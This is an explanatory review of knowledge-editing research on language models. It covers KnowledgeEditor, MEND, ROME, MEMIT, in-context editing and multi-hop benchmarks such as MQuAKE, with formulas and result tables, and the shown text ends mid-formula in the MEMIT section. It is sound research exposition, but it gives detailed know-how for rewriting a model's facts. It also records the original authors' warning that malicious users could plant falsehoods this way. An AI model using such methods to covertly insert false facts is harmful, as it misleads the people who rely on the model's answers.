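# Knowledge editing of language models: the research line at EMNLP since 2021

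## What is knowledge editing, and how did the 2021 EMNLP paper do it?

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model answers about one chosen fact, without retraining the model and, ideally, without changing its other answers. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and in the process it learns many facts, such as which city is the capital of a country. These facts are spread over millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and each weight plays a part in many facts. A fact therefore can't be corrected by overwriting a single entry, as it could be in a database.

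Language models learn some facts wrongly, and other facts go out of date after training. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) judged it impractical to fix a small number of facts by correcting the training text and training again. Somebody would have to find every passage that bears on those facts, and training from scratch costs too much. The new model would also get the corrected facts right only about as often as it gets any fact right, which was around half the time for the models they tested.

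Fine-tuning, here meaning brief further training on the new facts alone, takes much less compute but does a lot of damage to the model's knowledge of other facts. Zhu and colleagues started with a version of BERT, a Google language model, that answered 50.5% of factual queries correctly. They trained its last layer on 32 altered facts, without limiting how much the weights could change. The model then gave the new answer for 82.5% of the altered facts, but its accuracy on the unaltered ones fell to about 1%.

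In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) looked for a way to change one fact in a model without changing the others. They published the work in November 2021 at EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), a large yearly conference on computational work with human language. EMNLP's 2025 call for papers listed model editing among the topics. Findings, the conference's companion volume since 2020, publishes papers that were not accepted for the main programme but that the programme committee still judged solid, according to Paper Digest's *EMNLP 2020 (Findings Track) Highlights* (2020).

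In the 2021 paper's example, a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. The edit, written (Namibia, capital, Namibia → Windhoek), changed its answer to "Windhoek". The model also answered "Windhoek" when the question was reworded, and its answers to unrelated questions did not change.

### The task and its measures

Formally, a model f with weights θ maps an input x to a prediction. An edit consists of the input x, the model's current answer y, and the new answer a. The task is to find new weights θ′, without changing the architecture, that make the model predict a for x and keep all its other predictions. Nobody can check all other predictions, so a finite set O of unrelated queries, each paired with the model's current answer, is used instead. Another set, P, contains paraphrases of x, whose answers should change too. If x is a question about Namibia's capital,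 "Which city is Namibia's capital?" would belong in P, and a question about the capital of Russia would belong in O. The editing method receives only x, y and a when it makes an edit, while P is used for training and scoring.

De Cao and colleagues proposed four measures:

- Edit success (their "success rate"): the share of edits after which the model answers a to x.
- Locality (their "retain accuracy"): the share of queries in O whose answers stay as they were.
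- Paraphrase generalization (their "equivalence accuracy"): the share of rewordings in P that get the answer a.
- Performance deterioration: the relative loss of accuracy on the task's test data, or 1 − (accuracy after the edit ÷ accuracy before it).

Locality compares the edited model's answers with its earlier ones, right or wrong, while deterioration compares them with the correct ones. A model that swapped one set of wrong answers for another would show no deterioration but poor locality. De Cao and colleagues argued that wrong answers are worth preserving because people may have tested a deployed model's predictions at length, and other software may depend on its probabilities. Their question-answering model answered only 22.1% of questions correctly, so a high locality score for it mostly means that wrong answers survived. None of the four measures covers questions whose answers depend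 on the new fact but that don't just reword it.

The 2021 paper's method trains a hyper-network, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, or changes to them. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the families of methods that have developed alongside it. Locate-then-edit methods, such as the best-known two, ROME and MEMIT, find the layers thought to hold a fact and change their weights using a formula. External-memory methods store edits outside the model and use a retriever or classifier to identify the queries a stored edit applies to. In-context editing supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

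### KnowledgeEditor, step by step

The 2021 method, KnowledgeEditor, starts from the gradient, which fine-tuning also uses. The loss on the new answer is a number that is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which this loss would rise if the weight rose slightly, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient is a good guide to which weights affect this answer, but it contains no information about what else those weights do, so KnowledgeEditor learns from many practice edits how to reshape it.

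An edit begins with text. The query, the old answer and the new answer, joined by separators, go into a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions. A small feed-forward network condenses the result into a single vector h. Then, for each weight matrix W in the model, with n rows and m columns, five more small networks turn h into two vectors α and β of length m, two vectors γ and δ of length n, and one number η. The change to the matrix is

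ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ ∇L + B), where A = softmax(α)γᵀ and B = softmax(β)δᵀ.

Here ∇L is the gradient for that matrix and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The softmax function converts a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry of A is the product of one number from softmax(α) and one from γ. It scales the matching entry of the gradient and can reverse its sign, since the numbers in γ may be negative. B adds a shift that does not depend on the gradient entry. The factor σ(η) scales the whole update, so a value near zero leaves the matrix almost unchanged. The edited matrix is W + ΔW.

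This arrangement reduces how many numbers the editor has to predict. Both models in the experiments have a hidden size of 768, and for a 768 × 768 matrix the editor predicts 4 × 768 + 1 = 3,073 numbers instead of 589,824. However, scaling factors built from two vectors cannot pick out an arbitrary set of weights, so the finer detail has to come from the gradient. The gradient seems to provide it. When De Cao and colleagues removed the gradient from the formula, training took about ten times as long on fact-checking, and on question answering the editor never got past 75% edit success and 50% locality.

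The editor's own weights, φ, come from solving a constrained problem:

minimise over φ the loss on a, summed over the paraphrases in P, subject to C(θ, θ′; O) ≤ m.

(This m is a limit, or margin, and has nothing to do with the number of columns.) C measures how far the edited model's outputs on unrelated queries have drifted, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one query x′ that is

KL = Σ p(c | x′, θ) · log [ p(c | x′, θ) / p(c | x′, θ′) ],

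where the sum runs over the possible answers c. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. Suppose a fact-checking model gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and an edit lowers that to 60%. The verdict is still "true", yet the divergence is about 0.23. A slip from 90% to 88% comes to 0.002. For the fact-checking editor the limit started at 0.1 and went down to 0.001, so by the end even that slip, if it were typical of the unrelated claims, would have been too much.

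Solving this problem exactly is infeasible, so De Cao and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the limit into the quantity being minimised. Training adjusts φ to minimise loss + λ · (C − m) and adjusts the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to maximise it. While the drift C exceeds the limit m, λ rises and further drift is penalised more heavily. Once the drift falls below the limit, λ falls and the loss on the new answer counts for more. Two approximations keep the computation manageable. Each training step measures the drift on a random sample of unrelated queries, and for free-text answers, which are too many to enumerate, the sum covers only the most likely candidates.

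If the margin were tight from the start, the editor might have no allowable edits, and training might never converge. So the margin starts loose, and the procedure multiplies it by 0.8 each time the editor succeeds on more than 90% of validation edits. On both tasks, the final margin was a hundredth of the initial one, which takes about 21 cuts.

### Why limit the outputs and not the weights?

Zhu and colleagues had wanted something similar. Ideally, they would have let the loss on unmodified facts rise only slightly, but enforcing this over all those facts took a lot of computation, so they instead kept each weight within δ of its original value. With this limit, the BERT model from the experiment above gave 77.8% of the new answers and still got 43.4% of the unmodified facts right, compared with about 1% after unconstrained fine-tuning.

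De Cao and colleagues argued that distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between answers, because a neural network is highly nonlinear and a tiny change to its weights can alter the output for many inputs. Limiting the outputs directly was practical because most of the computation is done once, when the editor is trained, and not at each edit. To test their argument, they trained a second KnowledgeEditor with a limit on weight distance in place of the KL limit. It made nearly every edit but kept fewer than half of the unrelated answers on each task. On fact-checking, performance deteriorated by 35%, which lowers the model's accuracy from 77.1% to about 50%, the level of random guessing between true and false.

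### Experiments on BERT and BART

For fact-checking, De Cao and colleagues used BERT base (110 million weights), fine-tuned on FEVER, a dataset of claims to judge true or false. The model had to judge them from its weights alone, without consulting documents. For question answering, they used BART base (139 million weights), a model that generates text, fine-tuned on zsRE, a set of factual questions, some of which come with human-written paraphrases. For the rest, they made paraphrases by translating each query into German and back, and kept only those that the unedited model answered the same way as the original.

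Most of the new answers did not correct mistakes. In fact-checking, the edit reversed the model's original verdict, which was usually right. In question answering, the new answer was one of the model's runner-up candidates. This guarantees a plausible answer and probably makes the edit easier than inserting an answer to which the model assigns very low probability. The method does not depend on the new answer being true, and its inventors warned that malicious users could plant falsehoods with it.

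The main results, in percent, with paraphrase generalization measured on the machine-made paraphrases:

| Method | QA: edit success | QA: locality | QA: paraphrases | Fact-checking: edit success | Fact-checking: locality | Fact-checking: paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 | 100.0 | 86.95 | 95.58 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 | 100.0 | 99.44 | 42.24 |
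| Zhu and colleagues, all layers | 80.65 | 95.56 | 76.41 | 100.0 | 94.07 | 83.30 |
| KnowledgeEditor, weight-distance limit | 99.10 | 46.66 | 97.16 | 99.10 | 45.10 | 99.01 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 | 98.80 | 98.14 | 82.69 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on paraphrases | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 | 98.50 | 98.55 | 95.25 |

In the question-answering experiments, fine-tuning all layers always produced the new answer but changed almost a third of the unrelated ones. KnowledgeEditor failed on about 5% of edits and changed just over 1% of unrelated answers. It failed partly because it had only one attempt at each edit, while the fine-tuning baselines could take up to 100 steps. When De Cao and colleagues let it repeat the update until it worked, edit success rose to 99.23% and locality, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, fell to 97.79%.

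Fine-tuning only the first layer is the most competitive baseline. On fact-checking, its results looked perfect except on paraphrases, where it scored 42% because it had mostly taught the model a new verdict on one specific wording. This is a good argument for measuring paraphrases. On question answering, it beat the plain KnowledgeEditor on both edit success and paraphrases, but it changed 8.6% of unrelated answers, against 1.3% for KnowledgeEditor, and caused slightly more performance deterioration (0.41% against 0.11%). Whether KnowledgeEditor is the better method therefore depends on how much weight one gives these side effects. De Cao and colleagues compared the methods under 1,000 random weightings of the four measures. Their full version, with paraphrase training and repeated updates, beat the baselines in about 97% of the weightings on fact-checking and 88% on question answering.

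Training on paraphrases helped most where the plain editor was weakest, raising paraphrase generalization on fact-checking from 82.69% to 95.25% with almost no loss on the other measures. On question answering, scores were higher for human-written paraphrases than for those made by back-translation (92.06% against 86.50% for the plain editor), perhaps because back-translation changed the meaning of some questions.

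The table also qualifies the case against limiting weight distance. Zhu and colleagues' method sets such a limit, and on question answering it kept 95.56% of unrelated answers, though only about four in five edits succeeded. A tight enough limit does protect other answers, apparently by blocking some of the edits. The drop to under 50% came from using a somewhat different measure of weight distance to train a hyper-network, so I would not extend that result to every method that keeps weights close to their original values.

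KnowledgeEditor needs little compute per edit but a lot to set up, so it is impractical for fixing a single fact. The editor for BERT has 54 million weights and the one for BART has 67 million, about half the size of the models they modify. Training took roughly one day for the BERT editor and three days for the BART editor on four graphics cards, while fine-tuning the original models for their tasks had taken ten minutes and three hours on the same hardware.

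### Where the changes fell

KnowledgeEditor can change almost any weight matrix, so De Cao and colleagues examined which ones it did change. Fine-tuning spread its updates almost evenly over the whole of BART. KnowledgeEditor's updates were sparser, although nothing in the training rewarded sparsity, and they fell mainly on the weights that produce attention keys and queries. Transformers, the type of network used in all these models, use attention to mix information between words. Keys and queries set how much each word draws on each other word, and values supply the content that passes between them. The weights that produce values changed much less, which surprised the researchers.

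The place where an edit works is not necessarily where the model stores the fact. Changing which words a model draws on can redirect it to a different answer while leaving the stored content in place. De Cao and colleagues suggested that a hyper-network might serve as a probe of how a model encodes knowledge, but they called their analysis very limited and left a proper investigation to later work. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) later found that, for large models, editing the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, worked consistently better than editing the attention matrices.

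### Editable training before it, MEND after it

In *Editable Neural Networks* (2020), Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues kept plain gradient descent as the editing tool and trained the model itself so that at most ten steps would make an edit without much harm to its other outputs. They added two terms to the ordinary task loss, one penalising failed edits and a KL term penalising drift on other inputs, each multiplied by a constant chosen in advance. On a small image classifier, this cut the average change in test error after an edit from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points and left the classifier as accurate as before, though training took about 2.5 times as long. On German–English translation, it more than halved the loss of quality per edit.

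De Cao and colleagues objected to this approach for two reasons. It requires retraining the original network, which is reasonable for a translation system but a serious obstacle for a large pre-trained language model. It also relies on a penalty with a fixed weight, which discourages drift but doesn't cap it, so the outcome depends on choosing the constants well. KnowledgeEditor does not change the original model until there is an edit to make, and it adjusts its multiplier automatically during training.

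MEND, Mitchell and colleagues' successor to KnowledgeEditor, is also a hyper-network that works on gradients. It uses the fact that, for a single word position, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: u, the input to the layer, and d, the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. KnowledgeEditor computes the full matrix and scales its entries. MEND instead passes u and d through a small network that returns two new vectors of the same lengths, multiplies those together, and subtracts the result, times a learned step size, from the weights. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the network takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536 per word position. Mitchell and colleagues still measured drift with the KL divergence, but they went back to a fixed weighting, as in Sinitsin and colleagues' work, and dropped the constraint.

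MEND's change of design made little difference at the scale of the 2021 experiments. Mitchell and colleagues tested both methods on the same BERT and BART models, scoring the original query and its rewordings together. KnowledgeEditor had an edit success of 95% on BERT and 98% on BART, while MEND had over 99% on BERT and 98% on BART. But these models were small even in 2021, and each was fine-tuned for a single task. On models with 2.7 to 11 billion weights, almost none of KnowledgeEditor's edits succeeded.

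## Does an edited model use the new fact in related questions?

KnowledgeEditor again failed on larger models in *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an EMNLP paper that ran the same tests on ten methods. The paper's main models were T5-XL, with 3 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. On GPT-J, with questions from zsRE, KnowledgeEditor's edit success was 6.60%, compared with 98.15% for MEND, 99.18% for ROME and 99.23% for MEMIT. KnowledgeEditor left 94.18% of unrelated answers unchanged, but any method that rarely changes anything will score well on locality.

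The better methods also had weaknesses. ROME succeeded on 99.34% of edits on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) but only 22.23% on OPT (13 billion), because its formula requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse in OPT. Researchers usually undo each edit before testing the next, but when Yao and colleagues left the edits in place, MEND's scores had fallen sharply by the tenth edit and ROME's by the hundredth, while MEMIT's declined more gradually beyond 100 edits. SERAC and T-Patcher, which leave the original weights unchanged, were generally more stable. SERAC passes queries that match an edit to a second model, and T-Patcher adds one neuron for each corrected mistake.

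Locality, the share of unrelated answers that an edit leaves unchanged, depended a great deal on which unrelated questions were asked. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts to insert, the editing method ROME preserved 93.61% of GPT-J's other answers. This fell to 78.94% for questions about other attributes of the edited subject, and to 50.35% when the edited statement came directly before an unrelated question.

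### Aliases, reversals and one further step

To cover what the 2021 measures left out, Yao and colleagues added three tests of dependent questions to zsRE, and called success on them portability:

- Alias: the question refers to the edited subject by another name.
- Reversed relation: the question starts from the new answer and asks for the subject.
- One-hop: the question needs one further fact. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the city where he lived as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor.

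For the one-hop test, they kept only questions whose further fact the model could already supply, so missing background knowledge should not explain a low score. The results on GPT-J, in percent:

| Method | Alias | Reversed relation | One-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-Patcher | 96.65 | 33.62 | 3.10 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 |
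| MEND | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 |
| ROME | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| SERAC | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 |

ROME and MEMIT did worst on the alias test, although it looks like the easiest of the three. Yao and colleagues concluded that these methods attach the new fact to one name for the subject, so an edit about "the United Kingdom" might have no effect on a question about "Britain".

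IKE did best overall, probably because it puts the new fact in the prompt, so the model can answer questions about the fact's subject or object by copying. Copying doesn't answer one-hop questions, and on those IKE's lead over MEMIT shrinks to under three points.

### What in-context editing costs

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces IKE, whose prompt is designed to show the model when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it. The prompt contains 32 worked examples, then the new fact, then the query. Each example has its own new fact, question and answer. In "copy" examples the question matches the new fact exactly, and in "update" examples the question rewords it. In "retain" examples the question is about something else, so the answer doesn't change. One such example pairs the new fact that Messi plays tennis with a question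 about Google and the answer "Larry Page". A retriever picks the examples closest in meaning to the edit and places the closest ones last.

IKE needs the retain examples to keep an edit from affecting answers about similar subjects. Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-J preferred the original answer to the new one on questions about such subjects. The unedited model did so 83.2% of the time. With IKE, the figure was 77.0%, but without the retain examples it was 11.5%, because the model gave the new answer to almost everything. Removing the update examples lowered paraphrase generalization from 95.2% to 73.8%, while removing the copy examples made little difference.

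Yao and colleagues got much lower locality for IKE, 59.21% on zsRE and 35.57% on CounterFact, with a stricter measure that requires the answer to stay exactly the same. The two sets of results are compatible because a long prompt can change an answer to some third value without making the new one more likely than the old. The stricter measure is the relevant one for someone who relies on a deployed model's existing answers, and by that measure in-context editing has side effects even though the weights stay fixed.

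### MQuAKE: following a chain of facts

The one-hop test changes a single fact and checks one consequence. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also presented at EMNLP 2023, is a larger benchmark of multi-hop questions that chain two to four facts. The object of each fact is the subject of the next, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson), which together answer "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" After an edit changes the head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer should be Sunak's wife. The edit doesn't mention a marriage, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it already had.

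Zhong and colleagues drew the chains from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using 37 relations and well-known entities. They discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall, and had ChatGPT write three wordings of each question. Then they randomly replaced the objects of one or more facts in each chain and kept the case only if the chain's final answer changed. In one case, the first edit changes the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and the second moves that university's headquarters to Beijing. The edited model should then answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in Beijing instead of Emeryville.

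This counterfactual part has 9,218 cases, and the experiments used 3,000 of them. A second part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. A model gets credit for a case if it correctly answers any of the three wordings of its question.

For GPT-J on the counterfactual cases, with only one case's edits in place at a time, the results in percent were:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop, direct answer | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
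| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts. In 91.3% of cases, it could state every fact needed to answer a question when asked for them one at a time, but it correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that combined them. Zhong and colleagues inferred that the editing methods hard-code an answer instead of integrating the new fact.

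That inference needs some care, because GPT-J wasn't good at combining facts even before editing. It could recall every fact in the original chains but answered only 40.5% of the questions. Some of those answers may also have come from shortcuts. For example, a model can associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris without identifying the country the tower is in. A random counterfactual edit makes such shortcuts useless, so part of the fall from 40.5% to 7.0% may come from losing them rather than from the editing method.

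The last column shows the same pattern. When prompted to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought), the ROME-edited model correctly answered 37.3% of two-hop questions, close to the unedited model's 39.5%, but only 10.0% of three-hop questions, compared with 31.1% before editing. An edited model can evidently use a new fact in short written reasoning, but much less well when the reasoning is longer or isn't written out.

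### MeLLo, and how it copes with more edits

Zhong and colleagues took this as a reason to keep edits out of the weights altogether. Their method, MeLLo, stores each edit as a sentence in an external memory and prompts an unmodified model to repeat four steps:

1. Write the next simple sub-question.
2. Answer it tentatively from the model's own knowledge.
3. Retrieve the stored edit closest in meaning to the sub-question.
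4. Check whether that edit contradicts the tentative answer, and if so, adopt the edit's answer.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen, and the memory contains an edit that makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada. The model first answers that the spouse is Kushner, and it keeps this answer because the closest edit in memory is about someone else's marriage. It then answers that Kushner is a citizen of the United States, but the retrieved edit contradicts this, so it continues with Canada. For the third sub-question, the capital of Canada, it answers Ottawa.

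Accuracy on the counterfactual questions, in percent, depends on how many cases' edits are in place at once:

| Method and model | 1 case | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

MeLLo beats MEMIT throughout, but it loses much of its accuracy as the number of cases rises from one to 100. Retrieval is at least partly responsible. The retriever found all the edits a question needed 88.1% of the time with one case in memory, but only 59.7% of the time with 3,000. On the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, which involve one edit per question, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with MeLLo fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% with all 1,868 edits loaded.

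### A fault in the answer key

In the tests with many edits, an edit made for one question could change a fact in another question's chain, making the recorded answer to the second question wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that such conflicts had made 998 of the 3,000 recorded answers wrong. The conflicts matter only when edits from several questions are in place together, as they would be in a deployed system.

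The DeepEdit paper introduces a 2,002-question set with the broken cases removed, and tests its own method on that set. DeepEdit has the model propose a reasoning step, retrieves related edits as alternatives, and accepts only a step that is new, follows from the last one, contradicts no edit and is relevant to the question. With every edit loaded, GPT-3.5 with DeepEdit scored 38.0% on the faulty set and 53.7% on the clean one, while MeLLo scored 20.0% and 25.1%. The bad answers in the faulty set had therefore lowered both scores and hidden some of the difference between the methods.

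Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-question subset in September 2024. The MQuAKE and MeLLo results given earlier come from the corrected version, so they are not directly comparable with scores on the older one.

### Does the edit miss the layers that need it?

By EMNLP 2025, researchers were offering competing explanations for why edits in the weights don't carry over to related questions. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, attributed the failure to the position of the edit in the network. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). According to the paper, when the model reads "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", early layers work out the country at the end of the phrase describing it, middle layers carry the country and the request for a capital to the last word, and later layers find the capital.

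They tested this account by swapping the model's internal representation of the country at the last word. If the question was about France's currency and they replaced the representation of France with that of China, the answer should become the renminbi. The answer changed as predicted in 85.35% of cases on Llama 3 8B and 97.29% on Qwen2.5 7B. Swapping the relation, for instance from currency to capital, worked only about 56% of the time, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

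ROME changes an early layer, the fifth in these experiments, and the change takes effect when the subject's representation passes through it. If the edited fact is needed at the second step, its subject appears only in later layers, after the edited one, and the model uses the old fact. WISE, a method that modifies a late layer, should have the opposite problem. If the edited fact is needed first, the model has already used the old version before reaching the edit. The accuracies, in percent, fit both predictions:

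| Method and model | First step edited | Second step edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 16.66 | 7.81 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.57 | 8.33 |
| WISE, Llama 3 8B | 49.85 | 67.36 |
| WISE, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.33 | 33.59 |

But ROME failed on about five in six questions even when the edit was in the favourable position, so the layer mismatch, though probably real, can't be the whole explanation.

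To fix this, CaKE trains the model to use the new fact in several ways. For an edit that makes PersonX a citizen of Japan, the training text includes plain statements and small puzzles. In one puzzle, PersonX wears green, two other people wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so the subject becomes clear only late in the computation. In another, Japan is on page 6 of a book and China is on page 72, and the model must say which page PersonX's country is on. The training uses LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the network. CaKE adds them to every layer.

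Llama 3 8B edited with CaKE scored 57.3% on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions when answering directly, compared with 27.6% after LoRA training on the bare facts, 17.6% with ROME and 11.5% with MEMIT. The CaKE-edited model's scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the unedited model's. On Llama 3 70B, however, training on the bare facts alone reached 53.2%, against 65.4% for CaKE, so the puzzles seem to help larger models less.

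### Or does the old fact survive?

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, proposed that traces of the old fact remain after an edit and pull the model back to its original answer. They had set out the evidence in a 2024 preprint, *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*. Before choosing a word, a model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Their Retain Score is

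RS = (D_o − μ) / σ,

where D_o is the logit of the old answer and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. It shows how far the old answer still stands out. It can stay high even when the old answer's probability is tiny, since a very high score for the new answer takes up nearly all the probability.

After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave the original answer more often, and the correct new answer less often, on MQuAKE questions with higher Retain Scores. The number of edits per question could explain some of this correlation. The researchers added up the scores of all the edits behind a question, so questions with more edits will tend to have higher totals. In Zhong and colleagues' results with written reasoning, questions with four edits were also easier than those with one before editing (53.9% correct against 29.1%) and harder after ROME (5.0% against 23.7%).

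KELE tests the idea more directly by removing the residue. It keeps ROME's update formula but changes the target vector written into the layer. One part of the objective raises the probability of the new answer. The other is max(0, D_o − D_k), where D_o is the old answer's logit and D_k is the k-th highest logit. This term lowers the old answer's logit only until the answer leaves the top k, because lowering it further could damage the model. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report substantially better multi-hop reasoning on GPT-J and Llama 2 7B.

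The two explanations overlap, because if an edit to an early layer never takes effect at the second step, the model will use the surviving old fact there. But they differ on what should help. KELE still writes to a single layer, so if the layers are the main problem, it should help least when the edited fact comes second. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a design suited to testing whether the layers are the main problem. It tests ROME-style edits on GPT-J with 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second, varying the layers and making redundant edits. It also scores the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately, which distinguishes a lost fact from a failure to combine two intact ones.

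### Editing the written reasoning

A third approach edits the model's written reasoning. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes EditCoT, in which the unedited model first answers the question and then writes a chain of reasoning for its answer. The system looks up each step in a memory of edits, and the model checks whether any retrieved edit conflicts with the chain. If one does, a separately trained editor rewrites the chain around the new fact. This repeats until no conflict remains or the system reaches a limit, and the unedited model then answers from the revised chain.

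The editor needs training only once and on few examples, according to the 2024 preprint of the same work. The researchers had a model reason about 14,810 questions with the help of Wikipedia passages, then continue from each intermediate step without the passages. They kept pairs of chains that contradicted each other both at the first differing step and in the final answer. This left 459 examples for Llama 3 8B and 316 for Qwen2.5 14B. Across MQuAKE and three sets of more varied editing tasks, EditCoT had the best score in six of eight comparisons and the second best in the other two. MeLLo did well on Llama but poorly on Qwen, which the researchers attributed to its reliance on strict instructions and hand-written examples.

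Reason-KE, introduced in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025), trains the model's explicit reasoning instead of revising it afterwards. Its test addresses the retrieval problem that hurt MeLLo by adding zero, one or two irrelevant facts to the prompt for each fact a question needs, so a four-hop question can come with eight distractors. The comparison is imperfect because MeLLo ran on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the 7-billion-weight Qwen used for most of the other methods.

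CaKE's explanation also suggests why written reasoning helps. Once the model has written down an intermediate answer, the next step is close to an ordinary single-fact question, and the subject of that question passes through the early layers again. A model with edited weights may therefore use a new fact when it reasons in writing but miss it when it answers immediately.

The definition of the task has come to include questions that depend on the edited fact. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts them under generality, together with paraphrases. By that standard, an edit has only partly generalized if the model names the new Prime Minister however the question is worded, but still names the old Prime Minister's spouse when asked who the Prime Minister is married to.

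## What else does an edit change?

An edit can fail to update the answers to related questions, and it can also change answers that should have stayed the same. Much of the evidence for these unwanted changes comes from ROME and MEMIT, whose formulas show where some of them originate.

### ROME: a layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then repeated the run with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model's answer wrong. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token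 (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position the feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention.

A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices. ROME treats the output of the first as a key k, which represents the subject, and the second matrix, W, as a store that returns the value Wk, which carries what the model knows about that subject. Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris:

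1. ROME computes the key k\* by running the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and averaging the results.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer returns it. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is close to the old ones.
3. It changes W so that k\* returns v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

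The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The difference v\* − Wk\* is what must be added to the layer's output for k\* to get v\*. C summarises how keys are usually distributed, as estimated from Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many keys share. The update is "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

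In a toy case, keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit gives the key (1, 0) the value (0, 1). Then v\* − Wk\* is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key and still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). Its overlap with the edited key is 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times as much.

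In a real model, an edit disturbs facts with overlapping keys in the same way. The overlap should be greatest for other facts about the same subject, because the key represents the subject rather than a single fact about it. This probably explains why Yao and colleagues found that ROME preserved fewer answers about the edited subject's other attributes.

### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

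Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the formula to thousands of facts at once:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

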